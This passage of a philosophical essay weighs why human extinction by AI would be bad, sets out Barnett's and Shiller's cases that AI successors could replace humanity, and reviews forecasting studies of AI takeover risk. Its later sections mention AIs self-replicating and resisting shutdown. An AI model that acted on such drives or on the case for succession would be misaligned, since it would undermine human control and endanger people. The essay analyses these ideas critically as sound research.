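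Fanciullo therefore prefers the view that only the welfare of future lives counts, though he admits that it is less plausible at first sight. The conflict is real, but most people accept similar ones, such as valuing both liberty and safety without a formula for trading one against the other. The objection is stronger when someone has to say how large the loss from extinction would be. Someone who holds the total view can answer in units of well-being, whereas people who agree with Frick have to make a judgement and could reach very different answers.

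People could also differ over what has to survive. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that Frick leaves this question open. She doubts that most people, when pressed, use "humanity" to mean only all the humans now living. She thinks they treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of its members, and that many build their reasons for valuing it into the definition. If we value humanity as the species that makes music and argues about justice, a few survivors who had lost both might not be enough, even though humans would not be extinct.

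Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher born in Germany, argued that human extinction would leave nobody who could act rightly or wrongly, because humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do. He concluded that we have a duty not to act in ways that destroy the future possibility of such life. The duty doesn't depend on how happy future people will be or how many of them there are.

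An opponent could ask what is bad about a world without morality if it also contains nobody to wrong. A town that never had fires would not need a fire brigade. Jonas could reply that animals would still starve and get sick, and no one could choose to help them. But then responsibility is valuable for the good it does, and humans have done animals a great deal of harm. To establish the duty he wanted, Jonas must assume that responsibility is worth preserving for its own sake, which doesn't follow from the fact that only humans have it. Astronomers could also overturn that fact by finding moral beings on another planet, in which case human extinction would not remove the last of them.

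### Taking our own side

Some philosophers think that giving special weight to human beings as such is a prejudice like racism or sexism, and call it speciesism. Bernard Williams answered them in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* reports his own description of the charge as resting on a misconception that "involves an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

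Critics of favouring humans suppose that anyone who does so must think we are important to the universe, and they point out that we aren't. Bernard Williams agreed that we aren't, but nothing else is important to the universe either, so this is no criticism of us. In a passage that the blog post *Bernard Williams* (2013) reproduces, he wrote that the only way forward is to argue from what we care about and consider who might belong with "us". Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes "Which side are you on?" as the question he thought might be the only one left to ask.

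A set of college teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, makes a good objection. A person can deny that humans matter more without claiming to speak for the universe, since this denial is also a human judgement. According to the notes, what remains of Williams's position is a form of group loyalty. We still have to ask which group loyalties are acceptable, because a white supremacist also argues from what he cares about.

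Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that the philosopher Julian Savulescu made similar complaints. Savulescu said that Williams underestimates how closely speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership. He also accused Williams of relying on the disputable theory that a person's reasons depend on their existing motivations. Grau defends Williams against these criticisms.

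Williams distinguished racism from favouring human beings partly by noting that racists usually support their preference with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas someone who pulls a stranger from a river "because she's a human being" isn't hiding some other reason. This distinguishes the two attitudes as we usually find them. But it doesn't apply to a racist who makes no false claims and just prefers his own race, and we would not think better of him for being candid.

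If Williams is right, loyalty to humankind answers the charge that wanting humanity to last is bigotry. But it doesn't show that humanity ought to last, because a person can be loyal to a group and still accept that it will end, as old soldiers do when their regiment disbands.

### Whether the date matters

Humanity will end some day whatever we do about AI. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal perspective it therefore doesn't matter when. He bases the reasons for wanting humanity to last on what living people want. They want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children, and this wish can be a central part of an ethical life, though people can take it too far. According to Scheffler, Lenman thinks these "generation-centred" reasons are good but that other considerations can outweigh them, and he doesn't think extinction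 is desirable from either the impersonal or the generation-centred perspective.

Everyone dies, but it still matters a great deal whether someone dies at twenty or at ninety, and the same could be said of when humanity goes extinct. Lenman could answer that a person who dies at twenty has lost seventy years, while humanity isn't a person and can't lose anything. But on Frick's view, we have reason to sustain a valuable thing whether or not it can be a victim, and the certainty that a great cathedral will eventually crumble is no reason to let it crumble now.

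In a dispute about AI, this disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the people who would lose their successors this century are alive now and have generation-centred reasons to object. A follower of Lenman could sign the supporter's petition for those reasons, or could decide that the medicines matter more.

The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He allows that there may be impartial reasons too, but expects them eventually to favour hastening extinction, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice. His forecast is about how those reasons change over time, so someone could accept it and still oppose extinction now.

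Finneron-Burns asks what would be wrong with extinction under Scanlon's contractualism, which doesn't consider objections on behalf of people who never exist. The loss of civilization does not in itself give any person a complaint. The remaining objections are the pain and early deaths of living people, and psychological harms such as despair. She concludes that extinction would not be wrong if it did nothing against living people's interests without their consent.

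If, as the afterlife conjecture holds, the prospect of having no successors would empty people's lives of purpose, then under her contractualism they have a complaint against anyone who brings extinction about, even painlessly. Contractualism is a theory of what we owe to one another, so a contractualist can think that nobody did wrong and still be sorry that there are no people left.

### Three cases

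The differences between these positions are easiest to see in particular cases. In the first, AI kills everybody. In the second, everyone freely decides to have no children. In the third, a catastrophe leaves a small population that survives but never grows, so only a billion more people ever live, instead of the trillion in the earlier hypothetical. If their lives are equally good, the total view counts the third case as losing 99.9% of the future's value.

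| Philosopher | AI kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children | A small population carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffler | The victims lose the successors their work depended on | Bad if people lose heart, or if their work needed successors | Far less bad, though many traditions end |
| Cohen | Destroys something valuable that exists | Also a loss, though nobody destroys anything | Humanity survives, but many valuable things don't |
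| Frick | Destroys something of final value | The same loss | No such loss, if what makes humanity valuable survives |
| Jonas | Violates the duty | Violates the duty | No violation, if the survivors can still take responsibility |
| Williams | Humans should take the human side | Unclear, since loyalty might mean respecting the choice | Loyalty is owed to the survivors |
| Lenman | Bad for the people alive, including as a loss of successors | Bad only if people still wanted successors | People still have successors |
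| Finneron-Burns | Wrong because of what it does to the victims | Not wrong if it harms nobody against their will | Wrong to the extent that someone harmed the victims |

Most of these philosophers would condemn the killing in itself, so the first column does little to distinguish their views. The column also doesn't show that if the attack came without warning, nobody would have time to despair, and the afterlife conjecture would therefore identify no harm beyond the deaths. Only the further claim that the victims' work was worth less because nobody came after them would still apply.

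Views differ more sharply on extinction through childlessness. Even here, a reason to sustain humanity doesn't oblige any particular woman to have a baby, since her freedom may well outweigh that reason. Humanity could also end this way without anyone wanting it to. Each couple might decide against children for its own reasons while assuming that other couples would have them. The last generation might be heartbroken even though every couple had chosen freely.

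The small-population case most clearly distinguishes people who count future lives from people who don't. Someone who holds the total view would be nearly as upset by this outcome as by extinction, while someone who agrees with Frick would mourn the dead but be greatly relieved that humanity survived.

A person can therefore care about future generations without caring whether humanity continues, or the reverse. Victor wants nuclear waste sealed so that it won't hurt whoever is alive in ten thousand years, but he says he doesn't mind whether anyone is alive then. Another opponent of the pause might say "I don't care about future generations" and mean only that he won't make sacrifices to give strangers better lives. He might still be appalled at the thought of there being no future people. The supporter should ask him whether, if AI killed all but ten thousand people, he would be glad of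 their survival only for their own sake or also for some other reason.

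## Whether AI successors would make up for the loss of humans

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system that killed everybody might go on to build cities, do science and send probes to other stars. Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, thinks this difference undermines the usual case for slowing it down. His critics dispute his factual claims about AI, his ethical views or both, and they don't always make clear which they are disputing.

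### Barnett's argument

The argument starts from astronomical waste, Bostrom's reason for putting a tiny reduction in existential risk ahead of a long delay, and runs like this:

1. On that reasoning, extinction is overwhelmingly bad because a vast future civilization would never exist.
2. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would prevent that civilization.
3. AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity would probably carry on, and might build such a civilization themselves.
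4. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, no matter who has it, has no reason to prefer a civilization of humans to an equally happy one of AIs.
5. For that person, an AI takeover is therefore not an astronomical loss.
6. People who still think a tiny reduction in AI risk justifies almost any delay must be relying on something else, which is usually a preference for the human species.

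Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls the outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". He stresses that it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, and he doesn't want to be replaced himself. But he argues that eight billion deaths, unlike the loss of a galaxy full of people, can be weighed against the lives that AI might save. He would accept a one-year delay to AI that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks it would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented.

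Victor rejects line 8 of the case for slowing AI, the claim that humanity's absence would be a further and far larger loss, regardless of what causes the extinction. Barnett's argument does not challenge line 8 when the cause is an asteroid. It shows that the supporter of a pause left out a premise, that nothing of comparable value would replace humanity. Suppose that, in the invented case of a trillion future people, a trillion AIs live instead, each with a life worth 1 unit. On the total view, the loss from a takeover that kills everyone then falls from 1,008 billion units to the 8 billion lost by the people killed.

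Barnett also compares AI succession to the way each human generation replaces the last. Everyone alive today will die, and the people who come after us won't share all our values, yet few of us think of this as the end of everything worthwhile. The comparison applies only to the state of the world afterwards, because children don't normally kill their parents to take their place.

He doesn't claim to have shown that an AI civilization would be as good as a human one. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that the AIs would lack consciousness, pursue worse aims or cause immense suffering, but he complains that supporters of delay rarely make that case in detail.

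### The burden of proof

One critic answered that "AI civilization is about as valuable as human civilization" is a very strong claim, and that Barnett can't call people speciesist for doubting it and then expect them to disprove it. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilization could be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgement because we have little evidence either way.

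The stakes remain astronomical even if we suspend judgement. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the successors' future would be as good as ours and a 10% chance that it would be worth nothing. On the total view, the expected further loss is 100 billion units, more than twelve times what the victims lose. Barnett needs possible gains to cancel this loss, for instance an equal chance that the successors would do twice as well as we would. Someone who thinks that few goals lead to good futures will not accept that assumption. Neither side is right by default, so they need to discuss what AI systems are likely to want and feel.

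Barnett also thinks supporters of a delay must show that it would permanently improve the future, because even if an AI civilization would be worse, a delay might only postpone it. If researchers used the time to learn how to set AI systems' goals, the improvement could well last, because a system that controls everything has strong reason to keep its goals as they are. But Barnett doubts that a delay would help much. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that AI will become safer the same way. This is an objection to line 9, the claim that slowing development would make extinction less likely, and Fiona could have made it without any opinion about successors.

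### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is for a person with toothache and presumably is not for a doorbell. If the successors were not conscious, their civilization might be magnificent, but nobody in it would enjoy it. Barnett quotes Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland without children" to describe such a civilization.

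Barnett thinks the worry that AI successors would not be conscious rests on a confusion. He says it assumes that biological tissue has some special quality that computers will never reproduce, and he sees no justification for that. Many people who fear AI also accept functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on what a system does with information, not what it is made of, so they should expect sophisticated AIs to be conscious.

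This answers the claim that no machine could ever be conscious, but not doubts about whether a particular kind of machine would be. A functionalist still has to ask whether the systems that take over would process information in the right way, since they might be able to run an economy without doing so. Their own testimony wouldn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing can talk about its feelings whether or not it has any.

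Barnett also answers that the successors might be numerous enough, or their experiences intense enough, to make up for the chance that they feel nothing. If there is a 70% chance that they are conscious, a trillion of them are worth 700 billion units on average, but one and a half trillion are worth 1,050 billion, which is more than the 1,000 billion for a trillion humans. The arithmetic is right, but the argument also requires us to accept a 30% chance of a universe with nobody conscious in it, and some people who add up lives in other cases will object to that.

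Whether a system is conscious is a question of fact, even though there is no agreed test for consciousness. How much consciousness matters is a question of value, which people often overlook. Preference utilitarians think that what matters is whether beings get what they want, and some versions of this view don't require those beings to feel anything. Barnett leans this way. He expects economic pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, and he points out that the usual arguments for fearing AI already assume that it will have goals. One of his critics asked whether a thermostat, or a plant that grows towards the light, also has preferences. A guided missile has a goal in the sense that makes it dangerous, but hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by making it miss. So people can agree that an AI will pursue goals without agreeing that it matters, for the AI's sake, whether it achieves them.

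*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an earlier post by Barnett, discusses the idea that AI systems are more likely to be conscious if they share our goals. Barnett suggests that people believe this because they picture a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He supports this with a poll he ran on Twitter, which is weak evidence that the picture is influential. But it is hard to see why obedience and consciousness should go together, and many disobedient creatures are conscious.

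If AI systems will be conscious, that also matters before any takeover. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that developers would then find it extremely hard to avoid both creating AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. As supporters of AI succession become more confident that AIs can feel, they have less reason to worry that an AI civilization would lack conscious experience, but they should also become more uneasy about some ways of controlling AIs.

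### What the successors would want

Even a conscious successor might make poor use of the universe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote an essay on when it would be good for an unaligned AI to take over, meaning one that is not trying to do what its operators want. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* summarises his essay and stresses that whether a system deserves moral consideration is a separate question from whether it would be a good successor. For example, dogs should be treated kindly because they can suffer, but that is not a reason to put them in charge of the planet.

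Christiano cares much more about what a successor would want than about what it would feel. Suppose a successor wants paperclips and builds machines to make them, and those machines happen to enjoy their work. Christiano expects this kind of by-product to add very little happiness compared with what the same resources would produce if someone were aiming at happiness. A critic who replied under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly expected that most of the beings in such a future would not exist for the sake of economic production, but admitted that no single consideration makes a clear and strong case against unaligned AI.

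An AI's indifference could also lead to something worse than an empty planet. An AI that pursued only its goal might build vast numbers of worker systems that suffer, if that made them efficient. Pain may be a simple way to guide behaviour, since it does so in many animals. The AI might also spread across space and take over planets where other life would have evolved. If either happened on a large enough scale, a believer in the total view would consider it worse than human extinction by asteroid.

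Barnett objects to treating AI goals as random, because real AIs will have learned from human writing and companies will have trained them to be useful. He also notes that most people aren't devoted to the welfare of all sentient beings, so we shouldn't compare a realistic AI future with an idealised human one. Both points are reasonable, but his argument concerns a takeover. If an AI had killed eight billion people, that would be evidence about how it treats beings that get in its way, and we should think less of its aims than of an ordinary AI's. The inference isn't certain, since conquerors have often had decent and happy grandchildren.

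Christiano gives an example of a successor that might be good. People simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Their values might resemble ours because they too evolved and built a society. Christiano appeals to the golden rule, and would hand over control to a civilization that would do the same for others if it were in our place. A reader objected that such a civilization would effectively be aligned, which seems fair in the everyday sense of the word.

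Christiano would strongly prefer to build an aligned AI even if a probably good successor were available, because this keeps our options open. People who stay in control can spend another century studying whether to hand over power, and then do so if they think they should, but they can't reconsider once an AI has killed them. So even someone who thinks succession might be wonderful has a reason to object to its happening by accident.

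### Is it speciesism?

Barnett says that if the machines would be conscious, happy and well-meaning, anyone who still wants humans to occupy the future is giving weight to species membership, which utilitarians from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer have considered morally irrelevant. He compares them to a nationalist who cares more about the survival of the nation than about the people who live in it.

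Some people accept the description. One critic told Barnett that he valued human civilization above an AI civilization that had killed everyone, and was happy to say so. Barnett had little to say against this, since he doesn't believe that any moral view is objectively more reasonable than another. He claimed only that this one isn't impartial utilitarianism. He is right about that, and it is awkward for supporters of a pause who have based their case on total well-being. But it doesn't show that caring about humanity is wrong. Calling a value speciesist doesn't refute it, just as Victor's "I don't care" doesn't refute line 8.

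Other people treat being human as evidence of what a successor will care about, rather than valuing the human species for its own sake. They expect our descendants to care about much of what we care about, because those descendants will inherit our genes and grow up among us, and they expect less of this from AIs. Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how parochial the phrase is. The substitution is awkward for somebody who thinks North Americans matter more than everyone else, but it doesn't answer somebody who predicts, perhaps wrongly, that a stranger from Ohio will be easier to get along with than a stranger from another galaxy.

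Human values are a doubtful standard. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists, and say it is far from obvious that AI should follow human preferences. Barnett similarly asks whose values people mean by "ours", since his own differ from those of most people. One of his critics replied that a future can only sensibly be judged by the values of whoever is judging it, and that Barnett does this too. He counts sentience and preferences but not rocks, which is also a choice about where to draw the line. Barnett conceded that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view.

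The critic is right that people can judge the future only by their own values, but those values don't necessarily favour humans. For example, a woman who hates all cruelty is using her own values when she decides that a machine's suffering matters as much as a child's.

A thought experiment can distinguish the two kinds of concern for the species. Suppose the last humans die old and content, and the AIs who follow are as conscious, kind, curious and funny as the people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who thinks nothing has been lost was treating species as evidence of traits like these, while someone who thinks something has been lost values humanity itself, or at least something about it that no AI could have.

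Barnett offers a thought experiment. In one scenario, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone endures two hellish years and dies in pain, and then a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects most people would choose the first, and he is probably right. But the scenarios differ in how people alive now are treated as well as in who replaces them, so someone who cared deeply about the human species could still choose the first just to avoid the suffering. A better test would give everyone the same hundred years in both scenarios and change only who inherits the Earth.

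### Sorting the questions

| Question | Type |
|---|---|
| Would the systems survive a takeover and build a civilization? | Empirical |
| Would they be conscious? | Empirical |
| What would they aim at? | Empirical |
| How many would there be, and would their lives be good? | Empirical |
| Would a delay change any of this for good, or only postpone it? | Empirical |
| Do preferences matter if nobody feels anything? | Evaluative |
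| Is something lost if equally good lives are not human? | Evaluative |
| Do our values set the standard, and if so, which of them? | Evaluative |
| How much should we risk on an uncertain successor? | Evaluative |

Two friends, Ruth and Daniel, agree about every empirical question in the table. They expect that AI systems, if they killed us, would found a civilization of a trillion conscious beings with lives as good as ours. Both are appalled at the thought of the killing, and Daniel thinks it would be the only loss. Ruth thinks the end of humanity would be a second and greater loss, because she wants there to be people. Conclusive proof of machine consciousness would not change either friend's mind, since both already believe that machines can be conscious.

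Now suppose that Ruth has no attachment to the species. She and Daniel agree that a good life has the same value whether it runs on neurons or on silicon. But she thinks that AI systems of the kind companies are building will never feel anything, and he thinks that their lives will be rich. By the total view's figures, he expects a takeover to result in a loss of 8 billion units, and she expects a loss of 1,008 billion. Although they agree about all the values, their estimates are further apart than those of many people who don't. The same proof of machine consciousness would now bring her most of the way to his position.

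If Ruth says to Daniel only that AI successors are "just machines", he can't know whether she means that they feel nothing or that they aren't human. He should ask her whether it would matter if they did feel something.

### People who welcome succession

The economist Robin Hanson thinks of future AIs as our descendants. Our distant ancestors would have disliked many of our values, and we don't conclude that theirs were better, so he sees no particular reason to rank our values far above those of the AIs. He suspects that opinions about AI risk vary mainly because some people "other" the AIs more, treating them as a rival tribe. Some of his critics don't fit this explanation. One described a future of automated factories building self-driving cars with no one left to ride in them, and asked whether anything there has values at all. Another said he would welcome the end of humanity if he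 could be sure the machines would be conscious and able to reflect on themselves, so his objection doesn't come from hostility to outsiders.

Others have welcomed machine successors in similar terms. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them our "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has said that people should prepare for succession and not resist it.

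The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should bring succession about. He makes two empirical assumptions, that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we can fairly easily avoid giving them our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. His evaluative premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. He reasons that land, energy and effort are limited, and that artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans do. He concludes that the good and decent thing for us to do as a species is to let them replace us.

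Shiller defends the premise by comparing it with one that most people already accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose much more than we gain, even if our choice changes who is born. He argues that no clear line separates the two, since both involve choosing between a group with better lives and a group with worse ones. If Victor adopted Parfit's principle for populations of equal size, and if AIs count, then he should prefer a trillion happier AIs to a trillion people. A follower of G. A. Cohen could answer that humanity is worth keeping even if something better could replace it. Shiller calls our attachment to the species understandable but thinks there is no weighty justification for it.

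Shiller's proposal rules out force, requires nobody to commit suicide, and doesn't call for barring anyone from having children. People would choose to have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. A sudden takeover by a system that nobody designed to live well would meet none of his conditions. Someone could therefore accept all of his argument and still sign the petition for a pause, to allow time to make the successors properly.

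In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher recommends creating artificial successors for the sake of people alive now. He borrows Scheffler's claim that much of the meaning in our lives depends on others living after us, but denies that those others must be human. He argues that artificial beings would be sufficient if they perceived the world much as we do and shared enough of our values and interests. They might even be preferable, he adds, because they would be less prone to disease and so more likely to last. He does not claim that we have an overriding obligation to create them, and he admits that readers unmoved by Scheffler's asteroid thought experiment have no reason to accept his argument.

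Scheffler's is the easiest for AI successors to satisfy of the reasons for humanity to continue that don't depend on counting lives. A historian might be content to know that machines would read her books and argue with them, but machines that made paperclips would give her no comfort. Neither kind would give the cancer researcher much comfort, since machines don't get cancer. Frick's reason is to sustain humanity because it is valuable for its own sake, and a successor doesn't sustain humanity any more than a new species of cat sustains the tiger. A successor could satisfy Frick's reason only if what makes humanity valuable is something that can pass to other beings, such as music or the pursuit of justice. Williams would have us ask who counts as "us". People who had raised artificial children and lived beside them for generations might sincerely include them, but it is hard to imagine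 anyone including a system that was killing everybody they knew.

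## Ask about probabilities and values separately

The best-known attempt to collect judgements of fact and value separately concerned police bullets. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said the old bullets too often failed to stop a suspect from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse wounds. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them, and the public hearings did not resolve the dispute.

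In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described how they resolved this dispute. People had been arguing about which bullet was best, which depends both on what bullets do and on what people want from them. Hammond and Adelman split the question using three characteristics: how well a bullet stops a suspect, how severely it injures him, and how much it threatens bystanders. City officials and representatives of the public rated imaginary bullets described only by their scores on these characteristics, and the ratings showed how much weight each person gave each characteristic. Experts scored real bullets on the same three scales without having to say which they would choose. The scales had definite meanings. Severity of injury, for example, was the chance that a man shot in the torso would die within two weeks.

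The researchers calculated each bullet's overall score by multiplying each of its three scores by the weight for that characteristic and adding the results. With equal weights, a hollow-point bullet scored highest, but it was not the one the police had asked for. By the experts' ratings, it stopped suspects better than the old bullet and injured them less. The city council adopted it and the other parties accepted it.

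Denver was lucky that a bullet existed that had more stopping power without causing worse wounds. Otherwise, the council would have had to decide how much injury to accept, and ballistics experts could not have answered that question for it. A pause in AI development that also delays medicines is more like that harder case.

The method also depends on which scales are chosen. In *Defining Risk* (1984), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and two co-authors argued that choosing which consequences to include in a measure of risk is a value judgement. A Denver resident might have wanted a fourth scale, for how often officers would fire the new bullets, and the procedure doesn't show that three was the right number. Someone who asks only about the chance of extinction has already made such a judgement by leaving out a future in which humans survive but have lost control. The method is still usable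 because people can argue about the scales beforehand, but experts shouldn't choose them alone.

Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, discusses a similar division of labour in a science court, where judges would hear experts argue about factual claims. In his example, an opponent of apple juice claims that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful. That claim is specific enough to argue about, but Mazur points out that it is inherently hard to prove that an effect is absent or an event impossible. So it would be unfair to ask Fiona to prove that AI will never kill everyone, but reasonable to ask her how likely she thinks that is.

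In Denver, different people answered the two kinds of question. In most arguments about AI, the same person has to answer both, and being an expert on AI doesn't make someone an expert on how bad extinction would be.

### Asking about the probability

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most thorough work on the factual half of the dispute. As Hadshar recounts, it ran a tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, although the institute rewarded persuasive arguments.

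To find out why, the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to discover what divides them. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe.

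Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes a comfortable but permanent loss of control to machines. Their definition also excludes a future in which all humans choose to become digital entities, though someone who wants biological humans to continue would dispute that exclusion.

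At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, which would have happened without the project.

Such small shifts are common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

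### What divided the forecasters

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The participants might have misunderstood one another, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or held different worldviews that went beyond AI.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Differing expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The researchers looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's position. For each crux, they asked how likely an event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

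One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents who disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap to about 21.5 points. The reduction is small partly because the skeptics thought events that would alarm them were very unlikely, so they didn't expect to learn much by waiting for them.

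The two groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. Both thought there was a 5% chance that by 2030 researchers would find a theoretical solution to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, one that most people who had studied it carefully would accept. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. A supporter who explained such a solution to Fiona might therefore be addressing a concern she didn't have.

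Longer-run expectations and worldviews explained more of the disagreement. The skeptics thought that a long series of things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, while the concerned participants thought that a long series of things would have to go right for people to survive. Wesley, a concerned participant (the names are invented), compared humanity to a driver whose engine keeps getting more powerful and whose brakes don't work. He expected the driver to die but couldn't say exactly how. Blake, a skeptic, replied that a crash wouldn't surprise him, but that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1.

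The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These included extinction, AI causing the population to fall by half, and AI making people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| When a bad outcome happens | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
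| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The figures are medians for each question, so the first three rows needn't add up to the last.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, remarking that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. But this agreement covers a mixed set of outcomes, and people who agree on the total probability could be worried about different outcomes. Conversely, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found its focus on extinction confusing, because he thought extinction much less likely than other extremely bad outcomes, on which he roughly agreed with the concerned group.

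How much the timing matters depends on a person's values. A catastrophe in 2500 doesn't matter to Victor, so he would find the skeptics' forecast much more reassuring than the concerned group's. On the total view, a catastrophe in 2500 could still destroy nearly all the value of the future, so the two forecasts are almost equally alarming. Blake pointed out that 2100 is roughly one human lifetime away. A question that stops at 2100 covers the period Victor cares about but leaves out most of the future that matters on the total view.

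### Why the study doesn't show that values are unimportant

None of the four explanations mentions values, but values may still have contributed to the disagreement. The researchers chose the participants because they disagreed about a probability, then asked what would change their estimates. Like the podcast study, the project could not detect a disagreement between two people who gave the same forecast, such as Victor and the supporter.

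The study shows that participants who disagreed about the probability could give detailed factual reasons for it. It also has some evidence that a forecast doesn't determine what a person thinks governments should do. One skeptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. The skeptic was writing about mass death rather than extinction, which the skeptics thought less likely. But the figures are close to the two groups' forecasts for deaths on that scale within five years, which were 1% and 32%.

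Another skeptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When participants listed the best arguments for concern, the skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to include the argument that we should be very cautious about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely. Skeptics who think this way may support much the same precautions as the concerned group. We can't tell from the study how many would, because not all participants were asked which policies they wanted or what they would give up for them.

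### Later evidence about experts

The institute has since checked some of the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reported that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. But it also reported that people who made better short-term forecasts were not systematically more or less worried about extinction.

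This should make Fiona less confident if her low estimate depends on AI developing slowly. It matters less if her estimate depends on killing everyone being difficult, which was one of the skeptics' main arguments. Most skeptics already expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could control, and tended to agree that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim about turning systems off, and academics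 averaged 2.93.

The respondents who were least worried also tended to know least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to the claim, familiar from the case for slowing AI, that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running. Field suggests that explaining such ideas would help. Perhaps it would, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and his survey can't show whether the worry or the knowledge came first. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and roughly ten of those who replied were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

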